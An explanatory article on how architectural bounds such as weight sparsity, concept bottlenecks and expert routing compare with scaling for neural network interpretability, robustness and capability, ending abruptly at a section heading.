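# Architectural limits on neural networks: effects on interpretability, robustness and capability compared with scaling

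## What an architectural bound is, and how bounded and scaled models are compared

An architectural bound is a limit on how information can move inside a neural network. Designers either build it into the network's structure or enforce it throughout training. A bound may keep most connection weights at zero, allow only a few units to be active at once, or route every prediction through a list of named concepts. Other bounds limit how much text the network can use, require intermediate reasoning to be in words, or cap how much a small change in the input can alter the output.

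Most recent progress in AI has come from scaling instead. Developers keep the basic form of the network and increase its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data and the computation used to train it. People who build bounded networks usually want something besides raw capability, such as interpretability, which lets a person work out how the network arrives at an output, or robustness, which means the network keeps behaving correctly when its inputs change. Researchers disagree about how much a bound improves either one, and about how much capability is lost or extra compute is needed compared with training a larger ordinary network.

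### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which predict the next token in a text. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. If each word is one token, a good model given the text "Priya met Tom. Later Priya met" assigns a high probability to "Tom" as the next token.

The model first swaps each token for a list of numbers, its embedding. From then on every token position carries a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and each layer takes that list as input and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, write one layer as

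$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream and $h'$ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Since each step only adds, the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus the output of every component before it. That is a large part of why transformers are open to analysis at all: researchers can take one component's contribution out and see what changes.

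Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" and a "value" at every position up to it. The better a key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the stream at the current position. Two heads in successive layers are enough for the example. The first copies the identity of the previous token onto each position, so the stream at "Tom" includes the information that "met" came before. At the final "met", the second head's query matches that information, and the head copies "Tom" into the prediction. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for one behaviour, and Barez and colleagues describe this pair of heads as the induction circuit, which earlier researchers found in a two-layer transformer made only of attention.

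The remaining component, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's width. Each number between the two matrices belongs to one neuron. The matrix entries are weights, which stay fixed after training, while activations are the values that neurons and streams take on a particular input. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Tom", a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and 0.9 gives 0.11.

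### Total, nonzero and active parameters

Suppose the residual stream is 1,000 numbers wide and the MLP has 4,000 neurons. The first MLP matrix then has 4 million weights, almost all of them nonzero in a dense model. A bound that allows only 1 weight in 1,000 to be nonzero would leave 4,000 connections, an average of one per neuron. The sparsest models that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) are about this sparse.

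A dense 32-by-125 matrix also has 4,000 connections, but it has only 125 neurons, and each one mixes all 32 numbers in the stream. The sparse matrix has thousands of neurons, each of which can depend on just one or two numbers.

If we next double both dimensions of the sparse matrix but keep the 4,000 connections, it has 16 million entries, of which 1 in 4,000 is nonzero. The network is now both larger and sparser. At least half of its 8,000 neurons receive no connection from this matrix, but there are more possible places to put each connection. Gao and colleagues estimate that the information needed to specify which weights are nonzero is roughly the nonzero count times the logarithm of the total number of weights, so quadrupling the total adds about two bits per connection. They scale their own models by widening the network at a fixed nonzero count, and the wider network can express everything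 the narrower one could.

A third count, the number of parameters active on each token, matters for mixtures of experts, networks in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, lists 1.6 trillion parameters for its V4 Pro model, of which 49 billion are active on any one token. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gives the same active count for the French company Mistral's latest model, with a total of one trillion. Gao and colleagues class mixtures of experts, which people often call sparse, as weight-dense because nearly all their weights are nonzero, even though most are inactive on any one token.

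| Network | Total parameters | Nonzero | Used on one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense matrix, 32 × 125 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Sparse matrix, 1,000 × 4,000 | 4 million | 4,000 | at most 4,000 |
| Sparse matrix, 2,000 × 8,000 | 16 million | 4,000 | at most 4,000 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | nearly all | 49 billion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | nearly all | 49 billion |

The size of a bounded network can be measured in at least three ways, and one measure can rise while another falls. A bound fixes a ratio or a pattern, so the designer can still make the network as large as the budget allows.

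### Scaling laws

What that budget buys is fairly predictable. Loss on unseen text tends to fall as a power law in parameters, data and compute, each taken while the other two are not the bottleneck, according to the review *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), which also warns that the exponents are not universal constants. A common form is

$$L = \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}} + e$$

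where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens, and $e$ a floor that neither can remove. Power laws make for expensive progress. If $\alpha$ were 0.3, halving the first term would take about ten times the parameters.

The usual estimate, given in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is that training a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports training more than 400 models and concludes that the two should grow in equal proportion. Doubling both takes four times the compute. Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model used to test this conclusion, beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute by training on four times as much data. Its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter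 became a rule of thumb.

Even without an architectural bound, scaling is limited by the supply of chips, electricity and new text. A shortage of text affects some designs more than others. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) finds that mixtures of experts overfit more than dense models when developers repeat training data.

Bounded networks have scaling curves too. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) fits them for mixtures of experts with different fractions of the network active, and *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) adds terms for sparsity to the equation above. Researchers can therefore compare any bounded architecture with a dense one by checking where its curve lies relative to the dense curve and whether the gap narrows or widens with size, which a single pair of small models cannot show.

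### Why dense networks are hard to read

Most neurons do not stand for one recognisable thing, which makes a network hard to interpret from its activations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

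The best-known explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with colours. If one neuron stands for red and another for blue, purple can be represented as (1, 1), so two neurons hold three features. This is ambiguous, since (1, 1) could also mean that a red thing and a blue thing are both present, but the ambiguity matters little if that rarely happens.

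Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks can learn such arrangements through ordinary training. They trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network used one dimension for each of the two most important features and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

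Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is fully on, each neighbour appears to be on at a strength of cos 72°, or about 0.31. The other two features come out negative, and a ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero, removes them. Elhage and colleagues call the leftover signal interference. It does little harm when features are rare, because two are seldom on at once. A space fits only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it fits rises exponentially with its dimension.

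These results come from tiny networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez and colleagues still list superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that neurons can become polysemantic for other reasons. But the hypothesis has influenced the arguments for several bounds. If a dense network is a noisy, compressed imitation of a much larger sparse one, as Elhage and colleagues suggest, it makes sense to try to train the larger sparse network directly.

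The main alternative is to leave the dense network unchanged and analyse it after training with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Whatever the approximation misses stays unexplained.

### Measuring interpretability

No single number captures whether a person can understand a network. Researchers use several stand-ins, which can disagree.

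One measure of interpretability is circuit size. Gao and colleagues took 20 simple tasks in Python code, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at 0.15, which for the usual cross-entropy loss means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. A node is a single neuron or a channel through which a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and removing it meant freezing its activation at its average value. They then counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes. A circuit with fewer connections is easier to follow, other things being equal, but a small circuit can still contain nodes that nobody can interpret, and Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy. They spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits to check that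 the parts made sense.

Human ratings address the naming problem. Raters look at the inputs that most activate a neuron or feature, judge whether they have something in common, and say what it is. Agreement between raters is some evidence that the pattern is real. A stricter test is whether a description written by a person or another language model predicts the unit's activations on new text. The description "fires on dates" should fail if the unit also fires on city names. Barez and colleagues recommend a version of this test for explanations of behaviour, which measures how much more often people correctly predict the model's output with the explanation than without it.

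People can find an explanation convincing when it is wrong, so researchers also intervene on the network. They ablate a supposed circuit and measure how much of the behaviour disappears (necessity), or ablate everything else and measure how much survives (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues define necessity as

$$1 - \frac{\text{performance with the circuit ablated}}{\text{performance of the intact model}}$$

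The result depends on the performance measure. On a task with two possible answers, a broken model still gets about half right by chance. If the intact model scores 90%, ablating exactly the right circuit gives a necessity of only 1 − 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. This is one reason to compare the result with that of ablating random parts of the same size, as Barez and colleagues also advise. Unlike ratings alone, interventions of this kind test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation the network performs.

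### Kinds of robustness

Robustness is an even looser term. Adversarial robustness means keeping correct behaviour when someone deliberately changes the input to cause an error, for instance by altering an image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Testers measure it by attacking the model, so a good score shows only that the attacks they tried failed. Certified robustness instead requires a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output. The proof covers even changes nobody has thought of, but not larger ones.

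Robustness to shifted data concerns inputs that differ from the training data without an adversary's involvement, such as those from a new hospital, year or camera. *Ethical Implications of the Use of Language Analysis Technologies* describes a network that detected pneumonia in chest x-rays very well until researchers tested it on images from elsewhere. It had been relying on traces of the x-ray machine, because one machine served an intensive care unit where most patients were at high risk. A certificate of robustness to tiny pixel changes would not have revealed this problem, because using a different x-ray machine is not a tiny pixel change, so a bound that helps with one kind of robustness may not help with another.

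### Two opposed starting arguments

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known case against building structure into AI systems. He argues that over 70 years of AI research "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve a system. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over slightly longer than a typical project, the methods that can use more of it win. In chess, massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search and self-play succeeded in Go 20 years later. Statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge of words and phonemes in speech recognition, and learned networks displaced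 hand-designed edge detectors in vision. By Sutton's account, the built-in knowledge helped at first in each case, but its benefits plateaued and it eventually held back further progress.

Sutton's essay is better evidence against some architectural bounds than others. He argues against building in knowledge of the subject matter, "how we think we think". That argument applies to a bottleneck of named concepts, since people choose the concepts. It applies much less to a rule that most weights must be zero, because training determines which ones. Sutton credits modern vision systems with using "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution is itself an architectural bound, since each unit connects only to a small patch of the image and all patches share the same weights, and it scaled very well. Sutton's examples are all about capability, and he does not discuss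 whether anyone could understand the systems that performed best.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model is not good enough when the model helps decide on parole or medical treatment. An explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace the model, and any other explanation is partly false. Rudin instead recommends models whose form is constrained so that people can follow them directly, and calls it a "myth" that this must reduce accuracy.

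The evidence comes mostly from structured data, such as tables whose columns have clear meanings. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results helped the team find mistakes in the data, and fixing those mistakes improved performance far more than changing the algorithm did. On records from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score with more than 130 inputs. COMPAS is an imperfect example because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed it by hand and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. A more relevant example is an image classifier that compares parts of a picture with learned prototypes, such as the head of a blue jay. It was about as accurate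 as the network it was built from.

Rudin also offers a reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that are almost equally accurate, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that a person can read. The argument seems right for a table of criminal records, where very different algorithms perform about equally well. It is harder to apply to language modelling, where larger networks keep getting measurably lower loss. Each such gain removes simpler models from the Rashomon set, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a readable one remains. Rudin states the argument conditionally ("if this theory holds") and concedes that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build.

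Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) have since extended this position to language models in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They call the trade-off "an artefact of model design" and report interpretable models that match equivalent opaque ones. A match at one size is evidence against the claim that interpretability always reduces accuracy. Testing Sutton's claim about what happens as compute grows requires comparing both kinds of model at several sizes.

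### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing unlike models. Suppose a bounded network has circuits a tenth the size of a dense network's, but a higher loss. The bound may have untangled the computation, or the network may have learned less and so have less to untangle. Gao and colleagues address this by comparing sparse and dense models with about the same pretraining loss. One can then ask how much more compute the bounded model needed to reach that loss, which is one way to state its interpretability tax. Matching the models on compute instead shows how much capability the bound sacrificed and what it improved. Either comparison is informative, but comparing models matched on neither loss nor compute reveals very little.

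Comparing whole curves is more informative still. Tightening or loosening a bound at one model size produces a range of networks, from capable but hard to interpret to less capable but easier to interpret. The bound is useful if these networks are more interpretable than dense models with the same loss. Moving along the curve only trades capability for interpretability, so it doesn't show that the bound is useful.

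Matching on compute also requires deciding what to count. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (2026) counts multiplications per token. By its formula, attention takes $L(4d^2 + 2Td)$ multiplications per token in a network with $L$ layers and width $d$ that processes a text of $T$ tokens. At a width and text length of 1,000, that is 6 million per layer, and the two MLP matrices from the earlier example would add 8 million if they were dense. For a mixture of experts, the count includes the router's matrix multiplication to score the experts, but it leaves out picking the top scorers and the bookkeeping of moving data to and from them, which a dense network does not have to do. Counting only nonzero weights in a weight-sparse network would understate the compute far more. The count for the MLP would fall from 8 million multiplications to 8,000, although ordinary hardware also performs the multiplications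 by zero. A per-token count also leaves out memory. Mistral Large 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro use the same number of parameters per token, but one of them has to store 600 billion more.

Tuning effort is the hardest thing to match. Scaling laws describe what *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls "the fully tuned frontier", the best loss anyone could get from given parameters and data. Engineers have spent years tuning dense transformers and much less time on most bounded designs, so part of any measured gap may come from inexperience. Rudin objects for the same reason to comparing a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, and notes that the prototype classifier was trained without any of the tricks used for ordinary networks. But if a bounded design still trails at equal compute after several years of serious work, the simpler explanation is that the bound itself reduces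 performance.

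## What happens to interpretability when models only get larger

An architectural limit is worth its drawbacks only if scaling would not have made the network just as interpretable. Scaling plausibly would. If networks overlap their features because they have too few neurons, a larger network should need less overlap. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this idea with human raters.

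### Human ratings of nine vision models

Zimmermann and colleagues studied nine image classifiers, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. For two designs, they compared a version trained on the 1 million photographs of ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset, with a version trained on 400 million images. They drew 84 units at random from each model. In most of these networks, a unit is a channel, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image.

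Crowd workers saw nine images that activated a unit very strongly and nine that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new images and picked the one they thought activated the unit more. Guessing scores 50%. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

People scored about 80% on every model when the examples were real photographs. Their scores did not rise with the models' accuracy at classifying images, which ranged from about 60% to 85%. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, the newest designs, than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. More training data did not help overall either, although the later layers were easier to understand than the early ones in the two models trained on 400 million images. People scored lower when the examples were synthetic images, which an algorithm makes by adjusting pixels until the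 unit responds as strongly as possible.

The 80% came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were the most extreme in the dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues took them from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top, scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. People had learned what a unit did at its peak but rather little about what it did otherwise. The researchers also checked whether units that fire on few images are easier to understand and found no meaningful relation, which suggests that making activations rarer may not be enough to make a network readable.

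The experiment is dated in some ways. Its largest model is only 13 times the size of its smallest, and is tiny compared with current language models. It also relies on the assumption that meaning belongs to single units, and Zimmermann and colleagues conceded that the models might already be interpretable by some method nobody had found. Three years later, a researcher at Goodfire, an AI startup that studies the internals of networks, argued that this was the case.

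### The claim that ordinary networks are already readable

Cammarata's long essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) returns to GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Early interpretability researchers, including Cammarata, had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. One neuron became the standard example of polysemanticity because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

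*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a report by the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), describes how Cammarata's team re-examined this neuron. The older method synthesised the image that activated the neuron most. ImageNet is full of cats and dogs, so the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron was detecting. The team forced the synthesis to stay close to the activations that real images produce, and also looked for images that made the neuron's activation as negative as possible. V shapes raised the activation, including a fox's pointed face, a flame, the front of a car and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round shapes such as balls and wheels lowered it. On this reading, the neuron has a single function, distinguishing V shapes from round ones, and it responds to both cats and cars because both contain V shapes.

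Cammarata reinterprets a second famous case in the same way. A 2020 paper that Cammarata co-wrote described a car feature that spread into a set of dog neurons. The field took this as an example of superposition, in which the network stored the car feature in neurons that rarely had to represent dogs at the same time. After tracing and ablating the circuit, Cammarata's team concluded that these neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and facing the camera, which later layers use for both cars and dogs. Cammarata also says that nothing later in the network uses the supposedly hidden combination, and knows of no other published circuit like this one.

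Losing two textbook examples weakens the case for superposition but doesn't show that real networks never use it. Another experiment in the essay is more relevant to comparing bounds with scale. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same model size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the new last layer, 99–100% of neurons were easy to interpret, while retraining the original architecture still produced messy late layers.

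Scale cannot explain that change, because Cammarata held it fixed. Versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small versions, while the large ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Size therefore affected how fine-grained the concepts were, but whether a person could recognise them depended on the architecture. Nobody added the improvements to restrict the network, so they were not bounds, and their effect on interpretability was accidental. They do raise the standard that a bounded network has to meet, because being more interpretable than a dense network from 2014 would now prove little.

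The result is also hard to reconcile with the human ratings. 雷峰网 names ConvNeXt as one of the modern designs in which Cammarata found more than 99% of last-layer neurons readable, yet Zimmermann and colleagues' raters found ConvNeXt slightly harder to interpret than GoogLeNet. Some of the difference could come from the layers studied, since the raters saw units from throughout the network, and some from Cammarata's better images. The methods also differed, as the raters had to predict a unit's response and could be wrong, whereas Cammarata's team studied neurons at length and judged for themselves whether they made sense. Running the 2023 prediction task on Cammarata's retrained networks would do much to settle this.

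### From image models to language models

Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a dense Chinese language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Each neuron in such a model multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the product can be positive or negative, so the two signs can have different jobs. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

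Scale explains at most part of the jump from 1.7% to 90%, because the tools and the meaning of "interpretable" also changed. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and treats it as one function that expanded. That seems fair for "diy", but a patient researcher can connect almost any two things through a short chain of associations. Watching the order in which a neuron picks up its uses during training gives some protection against reading in connections this way. Cammarata also admits that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single thing, and says that a cleanliness score should be only a rough guide.

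*MIT Technology Review* gathered reactions to the essay in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public too optimistic a picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but not a significant update. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that nobody yet knows how much combinations of neurons matter.

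Hilton's and Cammarata's numbers probably measure different things, which would explain why they look so inconsistent. Similarly, someone can understand nearly every word in a contract without knowing what it commits them to. Potts's complaint was easier to answer with data, and Goodfire published some within a month.

### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, they kept only the most strongly activated expert neurons in each layer and set the rest to zero. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

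A difference in loss as small as 2.9% can take a lot of scaling to make up. Suppose that the part of the loss that depends on parameter count, $a/N^{\alpha}$, is a tenth of the total, and that $\alpha$ is 0.3. A 2.9% rise in total loss would then match a 29% rise in that part, which is what one would expect from a model with only about 43% of the parameters. These values are made up, and Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on capabilities as modest, but the rise in loss shows that the weak activations contribute to the model's predictions.

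They then had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write short descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because random text seldom contains near misses. If a neuron fires only on Colorado but its description is "US states", the judge will still do well, since few random passages mention any state.

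In a harder test, a model simulated the neuron by using the description to predict how strongly it would fire on each token. Tigges and colleagues ablated the real neuron, put the simulated activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage disappeared. The simulation recovered 73% of what could be restored. This is better evidence of understanding, although it covers only the range where the neuron fires strongly. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

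According to Tigges and colleagues, neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. This partly answers the worry that people understand a unit only at its peak, because failing to explain weak activations matters little if the network makes little use of them. But Zimmermann and colleagues saw scores drop at the 99th percentile, which is well inside that influential range. The two studies looked at different kinds of networks, and a written description may work better than 18 pictures. Tigges and colleagues also call some neurons genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have more than one meaning.

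In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that no one outside the companies that make the most capable closed models knows whether any of this applies to those models. Cammarata reports similar results in open models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3. However, the sparsity figures from Tigges and colleagues all come from the one Qwen model, so they cannot show what happens as models grow.

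### The same test on 23 models

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) ran the missing comparison on 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixtures of experts, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Tigges and colleagues had chosen how many neurons to keep and measured the loss. inneratom-ai instead fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token.

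In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Both trends can hold because the number is the share multiplied by the total, and the total grows much faster than the share shrinks:

$$0.379 \times 37{,}000 \approx 14{,}000 \qquad\qquad 0.215 \times 1{,}330{,}000 \approx 286{,}000$$

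The total number of neurons rose 36-fold while the share needed fell by a factor of about 1.8, so the number needed rose roughly 20-fold. For that number to stay at 14,000, the share in the largest model would have had to fall to about 1%. In a power law drawn through these two endpoints, the number needed grows as the total to the power 0.84, so doubling the total raises the number needed by about 79%. Two points are weak evidence for an exponent, but inneratom-ai found the same pattern of falling shares and rising numbers in all four dense families.

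| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100-fold | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23-fold | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7-fold | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4-fold | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

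In every family, the number of neurons needed per token grows more slowly than the number of parameters. The families also differ a great deal at similar sizes. The 2-billion-parameter Granite needs more neurons per token than the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, so something besides size must also matter, perhaps the shape of the network, its training data or its training method.

The test may overstate the rise for two reasons. A larger model starts from a lower loss, so 2.9% of that loss is a smaller absolute allowance, which makes the test stricter. The test also ranks neurons by how strongly they fire, but a strongly firing neuron may have little effect on the output, so ranking them by effect might leave fewer to keep. I would be surprised if either correction removed a 20-fold rise, but nobody has published the corrected numbers.

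Even the figure for the original Qwen model depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the experts that the router had chosen, and left intact a shared expert that runs on every token. According to inneratom-ai, counting the shared expert raises the proportion of active neurons kept to about 18%, and ranking all the active neurons together gives 12% for the same rise in loss, which is still sparse but less so than 7.8%.

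### How much of the cleanness belongs to the router

The neurons in a mixture of experts look unusually selective, in that their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens. This may be an effect of routing, because each expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it. For example, if the router sends an expert nothing but dates, a neuron that responds to any capitalised word will fire on "March" and "Tuesday" and look like a calendar neuron.

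To test how much the router's sorting matters in two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced it with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items, and sorted the same tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective. In these two models, therefore, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity comes from dividing the tokens into similar groups, which almost any sensible sorting method would do.

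The narrowness is still real for someone trying to understand the model as it runs, because the imaginary neuron never receives any capitalised words besides dates. But the router produces that narrowness, and the router is part of the architecture, so clean expert neurons are poor evidence that scale makes neurons clean. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) likewise finds that expert neurons are less polysemantic than those of dense networks, and that the gap widens as routing gets sparser. Some researchers now design mixtures of experts with interpretability in mind.

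The router check does not yet cover Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that Goodfire tested. Its choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, and inneratom-ai warns against assuming the same result there. Cammarata did find dense models and mixtures of experts roughly similar. inneratom-ai asked Goodfire for objections in the post, but no reply had appeared beneath it a day after publication. A second, forthcoming study by inneratom-ai is meant to test the 90% estimate directly.

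### Whether real networks use superposition

The argument about neurons stems from a disagreement about superposition, and several newer contributions suggest that the hypothesis may be right about one part of a transformer and wrong about another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs more compression. If the stream is 1,000 numbers wide and feeds 4,000 neurons in each layer, all the layers share the same 1,000 numbers, while each layer has its own 4,000 neurons. Linsefors argues that if features overlapped in the neurons as well, the interference would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

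*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives some direct evidence about what neurons add to the residual stream. It describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the token "John" on two questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, so the neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so a neuron that served two unrelated concepts through its output would tend to add both whenever it fired with the same sign. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

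According to 雷峰网, Cammarata tried to force superposition to appear in an early layer of InceptionV1 that has no residual stream, so information cannot bypass it. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All 10 neurons were readable, though each should have responded to a mix of unrelated features if networks pack such features together when they run out of room. Instead, each neuron covered a broader range of related features. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced 10 detectors for curves at different angles.

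The experiment is evidence against the idea that any shortage of neurons leads to superposition. It is weaker evidence about rare features, the only kind that overlapped in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, because curves are common in photographs. A language model has to store a vast number of facts that almost never come up in text, such as the birthplace of a minor poet. Shone and Dunlap found that facts were usually spread across many neurons, all of which had to be changed before the model got the fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

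If the neurons are readable as they are, there is less reason to analyse a finished model with a sparse autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. Overlap in the residual stream would still be a problem, because attention heads also read from the stream, and counts of MLP neurons leave out attention.

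### What gets easier with size and what gets harder

The evidence is weak that a typical neuron becomes easier to understand as models grow. Human ratings stayed flat across nine vision models, and Cammarata's improved networks could be understood at every size. The share of neurons needed on each token falls with scale, but the number needed rises, and so does the total number that someone has to label.

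Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that rating all 7,000 or so units of GoogLeNet would cost about $25,000. At that price per unit, rating the 1.33 million neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model would cost nearly $5 million. AI agents should be able to do the work for much less, so the cost of labelling may not be the main obstacle for long. But even if only 2–4% of the Gemma model's neuron poles could not be explained, as in Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B, that would leave between 53,000 and 107,000 poles unexplained, and a developer looking for a hidden behaviour could not rule them out.

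Combinations of neurons are even harder to interpret, because going from 14,000 to 286,000 neurons per token multiplies the number of possible pairs by more than 400. Most pairs are unrelated, and a person who wants to explain a single behaviour can trace a small circuit and ignore the rest. But someone who wants assurance about everything a model might do can't ignore the rest, and scaling alone has so far made that task larger.

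## Limiting connections: weight-sparse transformers

To explain how a network produces a behaviour, a person has to follow the connections between neurons, which counts of active neurons leave out. In a dense network, this would not be easy even if every neuron were easy to interpret, because each one would still connect to every number in the residual stream, and many of those connections would be accidental.

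*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes an accidental connection in a one-layer transformer. The model's strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raises the score of "utions" as the next token. In the training data "utions" never follows "IN", so the connection can only make predictions worse. It probably exists because about 4,000 tokens share a residual stream only 256 numbers wide, which makes it hard to raise one token's score without raising others too. Researchers call such connections interference weights. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so a person reading the weights can't avoid the harmful ones by starting with the strongest.

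Weight sparsity deals with this by setting most weights to zero, so most neurons can't directly affect one another. A short post from the OpenAI project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, contrasts weight sparsity with activation sparsity, which makes each feature active only occasionally but still lets it affect thousands of others when it fires.

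### Training with most weights at zero

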